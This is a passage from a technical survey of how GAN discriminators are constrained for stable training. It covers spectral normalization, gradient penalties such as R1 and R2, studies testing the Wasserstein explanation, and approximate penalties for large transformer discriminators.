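The third advantage is that spectral normalization tolerates high learning rates. Miyato and colleagues tried six settings of the Adam optimizer, three with learning rates of 0.0001 or 0.0002 and three with 0.001. At 0.001, WGAN-GP failed to train good generators on either dataset, while spectral normalization remained fairly reliable. WGAN-GP also used a different loss, so its gradient penalty may not be the only cause of the failure.

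*A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic et al., 2018) compared gradient penalties and spectral normalization using the same loss and network. Both improved on an unrestricted discriminator, but spectral normalization needed less tuning. In one case, a gradient penalty reached an FID below 100 only after at least six hyperparameter settings had been tried, while spectral normalization reached a lower FID after two. Neither method made training fully stable.

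Spectral normalization can be combined with a gradient penalty. When Miyato and colleagues added spectral normalization with a learned scale to WGAN-GP, its FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 40.1 to 32.0. *Generating Heterogeneous 3D Geological Microstructures from 2D Images* (2026) uses an R1 penalty and applies spectral normalization to every convolutional layer of its discriminator.

### Results on images

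The table gives Miyato and colleagues' best results for each method with the same convolutional network and number of generator updates:

| Method | CIFAR-10 Inception score | CIFAR-10 FID | STL-10 Inception score | STL-10 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 | 7.57 | 64.2 |
| WGAN-GP | 6.68 | 40.2 | 8.42 | 55.1 |
| Weight normalization | 6.84 | 34.7 | 7.16 | 73.4 |
| Orthonormal regularization | 7.40 | 29.0 | 8.56 | 46.7 |
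| Spectral normalization | 7.42 | 29.3 | 8.28 | 53.1 |

Spectral normalization clearly beat clipping and weight normalization, but orthonormal regularization matched it on CIFAR-10 and beat it on STL-10. Spectral normalization did better with the hinge loss, which stops rewarding the discriminator once real samples score above 1 and generated ones below −1. With this loss and a residual network, it reached Inception scores of 8.22 on CIFAR-10 and 9.10 on STL-10, compared with 7.92 and 8.72 for orthonormal regularization.

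The larger test used all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels. GANs with layer normalization or no normalization collapsed at the start. Orthonormal regularization stopped improving after about 20,000 iterations, while spectral normalization kept improving and reached an Inception score of 21.1. Miyato and colleagues believed they were the first to produce decent images from all of ImageNet with a single generator and discriminator.

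### BigGAN: collapse despite normalization

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) scaled up this approach. Its model, BigGAN, used spectral normalization in both networks, with more weights than earlier models and batches up to eight times as large. BigGAN raised the best Inception score on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels from 52.5 to about 99. But training eventually collapsed, with image quality falling from its best to its worst within a few hundred iterations, so the reported results come from copies of the model saved just before the collapse.

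To look for a cause, they tracked the three largest singular values of each weight matrix before normalization. In a few generator layers, usually including the first, the largest value grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. Directly limiting this value prevented the explosion but not the collapse, so the explosion was not the only cause. The discriminator's singular values were noisy and jumped at the collapse without exploding.

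Brock and colleagues then added an R1 penalty to the discriminator. At the usual strength of $\gamma=10$, training no longer collapsed, but the Inception score was 45% lower. With $\gamma=1$, the weakest setting that prevented sudden collapse, the score was 20% lower. Dropout in the discriminator's last layer had a similar effect. Limiting the discriminator less and stopping training early produced the best images.

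In another experiment, they took a model shortly before its collapse and stopped updating one of the two networks. The discriminator remained stable when they froze the generator. When they froze the discriminator instead, the generator collapsed immediately, and the discriminator's loss rose above 300 (its normal range was 0 to 3). The generator had quickly found images that the frozen discriminator scored wrongly, so spectral normalization did not make a fixed discriminator safe to optimize against.

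Spectral normalization also didn't stop the discriminator from memorizing its training data. The discriminator classified over 98% of the training images correctly but only 50–55% of unseen ImageNet photographs, which is no better than guessing. BigGAN remained stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations on a dataset of 292 million images, so the amount of data may matter as much as the limit on the discriminator.

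### Lin and colleagues' explanation

In *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020) studied the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to its weights, which the discriminator's updates depend on. They proved that for a ReLU network with $n$ fully connected layers and an unbounded score, the norm of this gradient for an input $x$ is at most $\sqrt n\,\|x\|$ if no layer's largest singular value exceeds 1.

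A limit on the Lipschitz constant alone does not keep the gradients with respect to the weights small. For example, the score $w_2w_1x$ with $w_1=100$ and $w_2=0.01$ has slope 1, but its derivative with respect to $w_2$ is $100x$, so increasing $w_2$ by just 0.01 doubles the score. With $w_1=w_2=1$, the slope is still 1, but the derivative with respect to each weight is $x$. On handwritten digits, Lin and colleagues found that some layers had extremely large gradients without spectral normalization, and that all layers stayed within the bound with it.

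Gradients can also vanish if the weights are too small. The standard LeCun initialization, from 1998, avoids this at the start of training. It gives the weights of a unit with $n$ inputs a variance of $1/n$, which keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer. Lin and colleagues proved that spectral normalization has a similar effect on random matrices. If an $m\times n$ matrix has independent entries distributed symmetrically around zero, dividing it by its largest singular value gives the entries a variance of at most $1/\max(m,n)$. The proof covers only random weights, but in their experiments the bound held throughout training.

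This helps explain why the approximation for convolutions works so well. When Lin and colleagues divided by a convolution's true largest singular value, the gradients vanished on CIFAR-10 and the images were poor. The true value is never smaller than the flattened kernel's, so dividing by it leaves smaller weights. Multiplying these weights by 1.75 gave gradients and Inception scores similar to those of the approximate method. Enforcing the 1-Lipschitz limit more strictly therefore gave worse results until they rescaled the weights, which suggests that spectral normalization's success depends on the size of the weights and not on a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

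Lin and colleagues used this result to design a variant that averages the singular values from two ways of flattening the kernel and multiplies the weights by a tuned constant. It lowered FID from 31.4 to 26.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 75.1 to 69.0 on ImageNet. Without the tuned constant, the ImageNet FID was 265 because the gradients vanished again. Lin and colleagues cautioned that controlling gradients is probably not the only reason spectral normalization works.

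## 2017 to 2023: tests of why the limits work

Researchers proposed two explanations for why limiting the discriminator helps. The first is that the limit turns the critic's loss into an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, which is a better quantity for a generator to minimize than the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The second is that a generator learns more easily from a discriminator with a gentle slope, whatever distance the loss corresponds to. Tests on image models mostly supported the second explanation. The limits also helped with losses unrelated to the Wasserstein distance, and critics that trained good generators estimated that distance badly. The tests also showed that a limit can be too tight and that its effect depends on other training settings.

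### Separating the penalty from the loss

If a gradient penalty helps only by making the critic estimate the Wasserstein distance, it should do little for an ordinary GAN. Fedus and colleagues tested this by adding each of two penalties to the non-saturating loss. Both penalties have a target slope of 1. GAN-GP used the penalty from WGAN-GP, which applies at random blends of real and generated samples, and DRAGAN-NS used the penalty from an earlier method, DRAGAN, which applies near the real data. Comparing GAN-GP with WGAN-GP shows the effect of the loss, and comparing it with DRAGAN-NS shows the effect of where the penalty applies.

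In their synthetic tests, the data lay on a line in a higher-dimensional space, so they could calculate how far the generator's distribution was from the true one. Each GAN trained for 200,000 generator updates, with five discriminator updates for each. Both penalties stabilized training and brought the generator closer to the data. The GAN without a penalty also learned the line, but its fit was worse in higher dimensions. GAN-GP was also more robust to 100 discriminator updates per generator update. On real data, the penalties improved the quality and variety of the samples, so they are useful even without the Wasserstein loss.

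*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) tested whether any loss has an advantage when every method gets the same amount of tuning. It compared seven GANs, including the original and non-saturating versions, the clipped WGAN, WGAN-GP and DRAGAN. All seven used the same network architecture on four datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. The researchers tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each method. Repeating the experiments would take one graphics card about 6.85 years.

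With enough tuning and random restarts, most of the methods reached similar FIDs, and none consistently beat the non-saturating GAN of 2014. Lucic and colleagues concluded that a larger computing budget can improve results as much as a new algorithm. Because scores vary with the random starting weights, they argued that papers should report the spread of results, not just the best one.

This comparison is weak evidence about reliability across network designs, because it used only one network, which already worked well. WGAN-GP's clearest advantage had been in training designs that failed with the standard loss. The seven methods also differed in both loss and penalty, so the study did not isolate the effect of limiting the discriminator. Kurach and colleagues isolated that effect by keeping the loss and network fixed, and found that gradient penalties and spectral normalization both helped.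 Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of loss matters little after careful tuning, but that limiting the discriminator still helps.

### Measuring the critic's error

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, compared critics with the exact distance:

1. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and calculated the exact Wasserstein distance between them, which was 41.21. This is possible for finite sets, where finding the cheapest transport plan is a linear programming problem.
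2. They trained a WGAN-GP critic to separate the two sets, using batches of 64 images and 300,000 updates.
3. They took the gap between the critic's average scores on the two sets and divided it by the largest input gradient they found. This corrects for slopes above 1, which would otherwise inflate the estimate.

The critic's estimate was about a tenth of the true distance. Changing the penalty's strength, batch size, learning rate or network did not close the gap. The task was also easier than in real training, where the generator changes after at most about ten critic updates. A separate test used a WGAN-GP trained on eight clusters of two-dimensional points, where a modest sample is enough to measure the distance accurately. By the end of training, the true distance was still 6.92 times the critic's estimate.

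WGAN-GP therefore does not minimize an accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance. But the generator learns only from the critic's gradient, which can be useful even when the critic badly underestimates the distance. These measurements do not show how accurate the gradients were.

### Why better estimates produced blurry faces

Stanczuk and colleagues then tested a more accurate method, which Mallasto and others had proposed in 2019. It places no limit on the critic $f$. Instead, it replaces the negative of each generated sample's score with the *c-transform*, which it calculates from the real samples $x$ in the batch:

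$$f^c(y)=\min_{x}\big(\|x-y\|-f(x)\big)$$

The c-transform $f^c$ guarantees that $f(x)+f^c(y)\le\|x-y\|$ for every real and generated pair in the batch, which is the inequality that a 1-Lipschitz critic provides in the duality theorem. On celebrity faces, the c-transform method estimated the distance between each real batch and each generated batch very accurately but produced very blurry faces. WGAN-GP produced realistic faces, but it estimated the distance poorly and its loss did not fall as the images improved.

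The distance between two small batches is a biased estimate of the distance between the distributions they come from. Suppose the data takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and each batch contains one sample. A perfect generator produces the same three values equally often, and its average distance from a real sample is 8/9. A generator that always produces 0 has an average distance of 2/3. Minimizing the batch distance therefore favors the generator with no variety.

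The same happens with faces. A batch of copies of the average face was on average 47.91 from a real batch, and a batch of cluster centers, each a kind of average of similar faces, was 39.44 away. The distance between two batches of real faces was larger than both. The blurry faces from the c-transform method looked much like these cluster centers.

Larger batches would reduce the bias, but far too slowly. For data with $d$ dimensions, the error with $n$ samples shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. Common image datasets may have about 20 dimensions, ignoring directions in which the images barely vary. Halving the error would then take about a million ($2^{20}$) times as many samples. Stanczuk and colleagues estimated from tests on a 20-dimensional Gaussian that an error of 0.1 would require more than $10^{20}$ samples.

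They also argued that the Wasserstein distance would be unsuitable for images even without this problem, because differences between pixels are a poor measure of how alike two images look. As evidence, they trained generators on a smoothed version of the distance, which needs far fewer samples to estimate. They calculated it directly instead of training a critic, and the generated faces were still blurry.

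This argument is weaker than the one about batches. The true Wasserstein distance is zero only for a perfect generator, so blurry images cannot score better than a perfect match. The version that needs few samples is also smoothed so heavily that it is no longer close to the Wasserstein distance.

### An accurate critic without the blur

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, showed that training with an accurate critic need not lead to blurry images. Their method, CoWGAN, uses c-transforms to train the critic but not the generator. The generator learns from the ordinary difference between the critic's average scores for real and generated images, so the errors of individual batches cancel out over time. A c-transform takes a minimum within each batch, which introduces a bias that averaging over batches does not remove.

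The critic uses c-transforms to detect violations of the Lipschitz limit. Suppose a real sample scores 5, a generated one scores 1, and they are 3 apart. The ordinary difference is 4. The c-transform of the generated sample is here the distance minus the real sample's score, $3-5=-2$, so the corrected difference is $5-2=3$. If the corrected difference is smaller than the ordinary one, some pair's scores differ by more than the distance between them, and the critic trains on the corrected difference. Otherwise it trains on the ordinary one. Kwon and colleagues proved that the best critic gives the exact Wasserstein distance even if the limit holds only between real and generated samples.

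On 5,000 images of the digit 1 and 5,000 of the digit 2, CoWGAN's estimate converged to the true Wasserstein distance between the two sets, while WGAN-GP's did not. Generators trained with CoWGAN produced digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images of similar quality to WGAN-GP's, and training was about six times as fast. Most of the speedup seems to come from using one critic update per generator update. When WGAN-GP also used one, it took 5 seconds per 100 generator updates, compared with 4.2 for CoWGAN.

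So the blur came from training the generator on batch distances, not from the critic's accuracy. But CoWGAN's results do not support the Wasserstein explanation. Its critic was more accurate, yet its images were only about as good as WGAN-GP's. Kwon and colleagues also checked the critic's accuracy on simple fixed distributions, not on color photographs during training.

### Smoothness conditions for a stable generator

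If the Wasserstein distance is not why limiting the discriminator works, a theory has to explain why a smooth discriminator also helps with other losses. *Smoothness and Stability in GANs* (Chu, Minami and Fukumizu, 2020) starts from a standard result about gradient descent. Suppose a loss has a lower bound and an $L$-Lipschitz gradient, meaning the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the change in the weights. With a learning rate of $1/L$, the gradient shrinks toward zero. Training settles down in this sense, though not necessarily at a good solution.

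Chu and colleagues applied this to a generator whose discriminator is optimal after every update. They proved that the generator's loss is smooth enough if the optimal discriminator meets three conditions:

| What must change gradually | Limit | Technique that enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| The score, as the sample changes | $\alpha$ | Lipschitz constraint, such as spectral normalization |
| The input gradient, as the sample changes | $\beta_1$ | Spectral normalization with smooth activation functions |
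| The input gradient at a fixed sample, as the generator's distribution changes | $\beta_2$ | Gradient penalty (approximately) |

The generator must be smooth too. Let $A$ limit how fast its samples move as its weights change, and let $B$ limit how fast that rate of movement changes. Then

$$L=\alpha B+A^2(\beta_1+\beta_2)$$

If $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta_1$ are all 1 and $\beta_2$ is 8, then $L=10$ and the learning rate is 0.1. Halving the discriminator's Lipschitz constant $\alpha$ reduces $L$ only to 9.5, but halving $\beta_2$ reduces it to 6. A Lipschitz constraint alone may therefore not be enough.

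The original and non-saturating losses guarantee none of the three conditions. The Wasserstein loss limits the score's slope but not how abruptly the slope changes from one sample to another, as the kink in the critic $1-|x|$ shows. In the Dirac-GAN, which illustrates the third condition, the best Wasserstein critic reverses its slope abruptly when the generator crosses the data, whereas with an R1 penalty the best slope passes gradually through zero.

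In this theory, spectral normalization and gradient penalties serve different purposes, although researchers designed both to limit the Lipschitz constant. This would explain why adding spectral normalization to WGAN-GP improved its images, and why spectral normalization alone reportedly trained poorly with the Wasserstein loss. It also fits Fedus and colleagues' finding that gradient penalties help with other losses. The exact penalty in the theory is an infinite sum involving the score and all its derivatives, and ordinary gradient penalties resemble only one of its first terms.

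The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a GAN that violates them may still train well. The theory also assumes an optimal discriminator, unlike the local convergence theorem for R1, in which both networks learn together. Chu and colleagues tested the predicted learning rate on CIFAR-10 with a very simple generator, whose weights are the pixels of a list of images. The best FIDs came from learning rates between 1 and 1,000 times the predicted value, so the prediction was safe but could be far too cautious. Below this range the generator learned too slowly, and above it the images got steadily worse.

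### The costs of too much smoothness

Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) showed in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* that a limit can stop a network from learning its task. They trained classifiers on "two moons", a dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. A four-layer network separated the crescents well with no limit or with a gradient penalty, but poorly when spectral normalization held its Lipschitz constant to 1. The fit was much better when they raised the constant to 10, or kept it at 1 and rescaled the data.

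The Lipschitz constant and the scale of the data limit how confidently a classifier can separate two points. If two points from different classes are 0.2 apart, a 1-Lipschitz classifier can give them raw scores that differ by at most 0.2, such as −0.1 and 0.1. The logistic function turns these into probabilities of 0.475 and 0.525, which barely distinguish the points. With a constant of 10, or coordinates ten times as large, the scores can be −1 and 1, and the probabilities 0.27 and 0.73.

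Spectral normalization makes the problem worse because it also restricts the slope where there is no data. Rosca and colleagues measured slopes across the plane and found that the gradient penalty had smoothed the classifier mainly around the training points, while spectral normalization had smoothed it almost everywhere.

The effect of a limit also depends on the optimizer. Rosca and colleagues trained two unrestricted digit classifiers with different learning rates. They were equally accurate, but the bounds on their Lipschitz constants differed throughout training, so the same limit would restrict one more than the other. In GANs on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization made training less sensitive to the learning rate when momentum was low. With high momentum, training was slower and more sensitive to its settings.

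Rosca's 2023 thesis investigated which effect of spectral normalization helps GANs. Dividing the discriminator's raw score by the product of its layers' largest singular values reproduced the benefit, but copying only spectral normalization's effects on the optimizer, by rescaling the gradients or adjusting a setting of Adam, did not. Discriminators without normalization gave many samples probabilities near 0 or 1, where the logistic function is almost flat, and normalization spread the probabilities out. The improvement was especially large with the original GAN loss, which suffers most from vanishing gradients.

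This suggests that spectral normalization helps partly by preventing overconfidence. But dividing the score by that product also makes the discriminator 1-Lipschitz, so the benefit in this experiment could come from less extreme scores, a gentler slope, or both.

The results were different in reinforcement learning, where Rosca applied spectral normalization to networks that estimate the future reward of each action in Atari games. Normalizing a few layers improved performance, but changes to the optimizer alone worked as well. In some tests, normalizing several layers performed worse than normalizing none.

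## 2025 to 2026: limits on large and transformer discriminators

Most of the evidence so far comes from small convolutional networks. By 2025, the leading image and video generators were diffusion models, which generate by removing noise over many steps. A GAN needs only one step, so researchers returned to adversarial training for speed. Their discriminators were often transformers, some with billions of parameters, and the usual limits were hard to compute or guarantee for these networks.

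### R3GAN's paired loss

An ordinary discriminator scores each sample separately. The generator can satisfy it by moving all its samples just past one boundary, even if they look alike. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, instead used a loss from 2018 that compares each generated sample with a real one. The discriminator of their model, R3GAN, maximizes

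$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(x)-s(G(z))\big)\big]$$

and the generator works against it. If the real sample scores 3 and the generated one −1, the discriminator gives the correct ordering a probability of $\sigma(4)\approx0.98$. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Earlier work by Sun and others had proved that this loss has no local minima in which the generator leaves out part of the data, whereas the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad ones.

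Training can still fail to reach the good minimum. In the Dirac-GAN, the real sample always scores 0, so subtracting its score has no effect. Huang and colleagues proved that the paired loss, like the ordinary one, converges locally with R1 or R2 but does not always converge without them.

### R1 alone and R1 with R2

In practice both penalties were needed, although the theorem requires only one. Huang and colleagues trained a small residual network on StackedMNIST, a dataset whose images each combine three handwritten digits, with all 1,000 combinations equally common. They used a digit classifier to count how many combinations each generator produced. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of generated combinations and a uniform distribution, so lower is better.

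| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | R1 | Diverged | – |
| Ordinary | R1 | Diverged | – |

The penalties kept training stable, and the paired loss produced the variety in the generator's samples. With R1 alone, the discriminator's gradient at generated samples exploded, and no penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 prevented this. R1 penalizes the slope only at real samples. Early in training, a stage the local convergence theorem does not cover, the generated samples are far from the real ones, so a powerful discriminator can be flat at the real data and extremely steep elsewhere.

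R1 alone sometimes works. Mescheder and colleagues used it for faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels, and StyleGAN2, for years a standard GAN for faces, also relies on it.

### How good the images were

Huang and colleagues then removed StyleGAN2's many special techniques and rebuilt it with newer network designs. In short training runs on faces, removing the techniques raised FID from 7.52 to 12.46. Switching to the paired loss with both penalties lowered it only to 11.65, and the new network lowered it to 7.05. They credit the paired loss's stability with making the new network possible. But every run with the new network used this loss, so the runs don't show whether the old loss would have worked as well.

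With full training, R3GAN did better than StyleGAN2 and several diffusion models:

| Dataset | R3GAN's FID | Another GAN | A diffusion model (network evaluations per image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 by 256 | 2.75 | 3.78 (StyleGAN2) | 4.98 (200) |
| Faces, 64 by 64 | 1.95 | 3.32 (StyleGAN2) | 2.39 (79) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.42 (StyleGAN2 with data augmentation) | 2.48 (35) |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 2.09 | 4.06 (a deeper BigGAN) | 2.23 (79) |

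The table leaves out GANs whose discriminators contain a network pretrained on ImageNet, such as StyleGAN-XL, which had an FID of 1.52 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Such a discriminator can lower FID without making the images look better, because FID also uses a network trained on ImageNet. R3GAN's ImageNet images were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues had not tested it on ImageNet at higher resolutions or on generating images from text.

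### Approximating R1 in an 8-billion-parameter discriminator

In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger GAN, with about 8 billion parameters each in the generator and the discriminator. They started from a text-to-video diffusion transformer and first trained it to imitate its own many-step output in one step, which gave blurry results. They then trained it as a GAN against real images and videos.

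A discriminator of this size was prone to collapse, and exact R1 could not be used to prevent it. Like the WGAN-GP penalty, R1 needs second derivatives, which three standard tools for training large transformers did not support: FSDP, which spreads a model over many processors; gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate values; and FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention.

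The substitute adds a little Gaussian noise $\xi$ to a real sample and penalizes the change in its score:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s(x+\xi)-s(x))^2\big]$$

To see why this approximates R1, write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla s(x)$ and let each coordinate of the noise have variance $v$. For small noise, the change in score is approximately the slope times the step:

$$s(x+\xi)-s(x)\approx\sum_i g_i\,\xi_i$$

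Squaring this sum gives terms $g_i^2\xi_i^2$, which average to $g_i^2v$, and cross terms $g_ig_j\xi_i\xi_j$, which average to zero because the coordinates of the noise are independent. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(s(x+\xi)-s(x))^2\big]\approx v\,\|\nabla s(x)\|^2$$

The substitute is approximately R1 with $\gamma=2\lambda v$. For example, if the gradient is $(3,4)$ and $v=0.01$, the average squared change is $0.01\times25=0.25$.

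A single draw of noise can be misleading. The step $(0.08,-0.06)$ is perpendicular to this gradient, so it leaves the score unchanged even though the slope is 5. Adler and Lunz had suspected this weakness in earlier penalties that compared scores. Here the directions are random, so the errors average out. For one sample, the estimate's standard deviation is about 1.4 times the true value. If all the gradients are equally long, it falls to about 1.5% of the true value over a batch of 9,062 images, the size Lin and colleagues used.

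The approximation also differs from R1 where the score is curved. If the score peaks exactly at a real sample, its slope there is zero, so the R1 penalty is zero. The approximation still gives a small penalty, because the score falls in every direction from the sample.

Lin and colleagues applied the penalty at every discriminator update, with $\lambda=100$ and a noise setting of 0.01 for images and 0.1 for videos. They call this setting a variance. If it is, the penalty is equivalent to R1 with $\gamma=2$ for images and $\gamma=20$ for videos. If it is a standard deviation, as in later versions of the method, the equivalent values are 0.02 and 2.

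Without the penalty, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced plain colored plates, whereas with it the loss stayed above zero and training continued. This is clear evidence that the penalty was necessary in this setup. It was not sufficient, since training the original diffusion model directly as a GAN, without first making it a one-step generator, also led to collapse. Even in the successful image run, quality began to decline after only 350 generator updates.

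The resulting model generated two seconds of video at 1280 by 720 pixels in one step. Human raters preferred its detail and realism to those of the original 25-step model but found more structural errors in its objects and bodies.

### Later uses of the approximation

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SeedVR2*, used the same approach to restore low-quality video. With the original recipe, performance deteriorated after long training, for example after 20,000 iterations. They switched to R3GAN's paired loss and added an approximate R2, which perturbs generated samples in the same way. They gave each penalty a weight of 1,000. Training became more stable, and LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, fell from 0.310 to 0.278. The average error in pixel values hardly changed. Because they changed the loss and added R2 at the same time, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

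*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) applied this combination to ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the kind of test that R3GAN lacked. The generator and discriminator were both transformers that worked on compressed versions of the images. The paper divided the squared change in score by the noise variance, so the penalty's strength does not depend on the amount of noise. The largest model reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 passes through the data. A leading one-step model trained without a discriminator had reached 3.43 after 240 passes, and the best many-step diffusion model in the comparison scored 1.35.

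The penalties alone did not make larger models stable. A model diverged when trained with the learning rate of the next smaller one, so Hyun and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion to the network's width. They also trained the discriminator to reproduce the features of a pretrained vision model, which improved the images considerably. With these additions, GANs were competitive again among one-step generators, though the method was less simple than R3GAN's. GANs then lost their lead to a one-step method based on optimal transport, for which *One-Step Generative Modeling via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) reports an FID of 1.22.

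*VDOT++* (2026) also uses approximate R1 to train a video generator that needs only a few steps. In *One-Forcing*, Feng, Cui and colleagues (2026) combined a GAN loss with guidance from a larger diffusion model. Training was stable without R1 or R2 when their generator produced one frame at a time, but needed both when it produced three. The frame-by-frame version also scored higher on VBench, a test of video quality (83.76 against 81.60), and took 200 iterations instead of 750. Feng and colleagues suggest that shorter steps make it easier to trace the discriminator's output for a whole video back to individual predictions.

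Gradient penalties do not always prevent vanishing gradients. For one-step generation, *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) includes both the R1 and R2 penalties in the discriminator's loss. According to *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, such models still suffer from vanishing gradients and also depend on augmenting the discriminator's data and resetting the discriminator during training.

### Exact penalties with a frozen backbone

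By October 2026, the fast attention programs still could not differentiate a gradient. *AgentGarten* (2026), which trains a video model to render virtual worlds, avoids the problem by freezing most of the discriminator. A pretrained backbone $B$ turns the sample into features, and only a small head $h$ learns to score them, so $s(x)=h(B(x))$. Let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the sample, and let $u$ be the gradient of the head's score with respect to the features. By the chain rule, the input gradient is $g=A^\top u$. If $\phi$ denotes the head's weights, then

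$$\nabla_\phi\|g\|^2=2\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial\phi}\right)^{\!\top}Ag$$

Training does not change $A$, because the backbone is frozen. The program can therefore compute each R1 or R2 penalty as follows:

1. Run an ordinary backward pass through the head and backbone to find $g$.
2. Carry $g$ forward through the backbone to find $Ag$, the direction in which the features move when the sample moves along $g$.
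3. Differentiate the head's slope in that direction with respect to the head's weights.

Only the last step needs second derivatives, and it involves only the small head. The penalty is exact and uses no random noise. The drawback is a less adaptable discriminator, and Lin and colleagues had found that training all of the discriminator's weights gave better images. In the published comparison for *AgentGarten*, training with a discriminator gave sharper long videos than training without one, but the comparison does not test the exact penalty separately.

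*OSOR* (2026), a method for removing objects from images, also freezes the backbone but computes R1 with respect to the features instead of the image. This takes less compute but limits only the head. If some change in the image produces a change ten times as large in the features, a head with slope 1 can still give the whole discriminator a slope of 10.

### Why ordinary attention has no Lipschitz constant

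A gradient penalty keeps a transformer's slope small at chosen samples. Self-attention makes it harder to guarantee a limit everywhere. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or image patches. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them, and the weights depend on the dot products between tokens.

Suppose the tokens are the single numbers $0$, $R$ and $-R$, and every weight in the layer is 1. The output for a token $q$ averages the three tokens in proportion to $e^{qx}$, where $x$ is the token being averaged. At $q=0$ all three count equally, so the output is 0. If the first token moves from 0 to a small number $\delta$, the average tilts toward $R$, and the output becomes approximately

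$$\frac{2R^2+1}{3}\,\delta$$

The slope is 1 for $R=1$, 67 for $R=10$ and about 6,667 for $R=100$. It has no upper limit if the tokens can be arbitrarily large. Spectral normalization cannot prevent this, since the largest singular value of each weight matrix in the example is already 1.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that standard self-attention is not Lipschitz and proposed a Lipschitz version that compares tokens by distance instead of dot product and uses the same weight matrix for both sides of the comparison. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proved that standard self-attention is Lipschitz if no token exceeds a fixed size, with a constant that grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens.

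### Transformers trained under a global bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformer language models, rather than discriminators, with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound on the whole network. They removed layer normalization, scaled down the dot products in attention, and limited the norms of the weight matrices after every update. To keep residual connections from raising the bound, they replaced the sum of a layer's input and output with a weighted average. In a network of $N$ layers, the layer's output has a weight of $1/N$.

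On Shakespeare's text, a small model with a bound below 2 predicted 60% of tokens correctly. Internet text was much harder for models of 145 million parameters:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Tightly constrained | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Loosely constrained | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

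A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless as a guarantee, because it allows the output to change by 1 when the input moves by $10^{-264}$. The bound is so large because the matrices could stretch their inputs by up to 16 (in a rescaled version of the spectral norm), and these factors multiply across layers, as in the product bound for spectral normalization. The model's true Lipschitz constant may be far lower. On one large batch, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline.

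The weight limits were still useful because they let the modified network, which had none of the usual normalization, train stably instead of diverging. A discriminator might lose less accuracy under a tight bound than these models did, since it produces one score instead of choosing among thousands of tokens, but Newhouse and colleagues did not test this.

### Global bounds and local penalties

A global bound on a judge's slope and a local gradient penalty are different constraints, and neither implies the other. Suppose a discriminator is flat within 0.1 of every real and generated sample, but its score jumps by 10 over a distance of 0.1 somewhere between them. R1 and R2 are zero, and their approximations are nearly zero if the noise is small, yet the Lipschitz constant is at least 100. If the generator's samples move into that gap, they will reach a steep slope that the penalty did not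 previously cover.

The score $s(x)=x$ satisfies a global bound of 1 but has slope 1 at the real data, which R1 penalizes. A global bound therefore protects against inputs the judge has not seen, while a zero-centered penalty helps training converge. The approximate penalty can be computed from scores alone, and researchers have also tried perturbation penalties on text judges.

In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) used both kinds of limit to turn a text-to-image diffusion model into a one-step generator. Their discriminator reads images through a frozen vision model and scores them with small trainable heads. An ordinary transformer head collapsed, so they applied spectral normalization to its weight matrices, scaled down its residual connections, and rescaled its query and key vectors to length 1. With these changes, a head of about the same size trained successfully and reached an FID of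 14.54, compared with 19.02 for a smaller convolutional head. The comparison does not show which change mattered most.

The proof of their Lipschitz bound assumes that the vectors stay above some minimum length before they are rescaled to length 1. Without a minimum, rescaling can greatly increase the distance between short vectors. For example, two opposite vectors of length 0.01 are 0.02 apart before rescaling and 2 apart after it. The proof also covers only the heads, not the frozen vision model.

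The discriminator gives each image many scores, one for each position at several depths of the vision model. The usual R1 penalty for such a discriminator averages the scores before taking the gradient, so steep slopes can cancel out. If one score has slope 5 and another −5, their average has slope 0 and the penalty is zero. Li and colleagues instead penalize the sum of the squared slopes, here 50, and estimate it with little computation by using a random combination of the scores.

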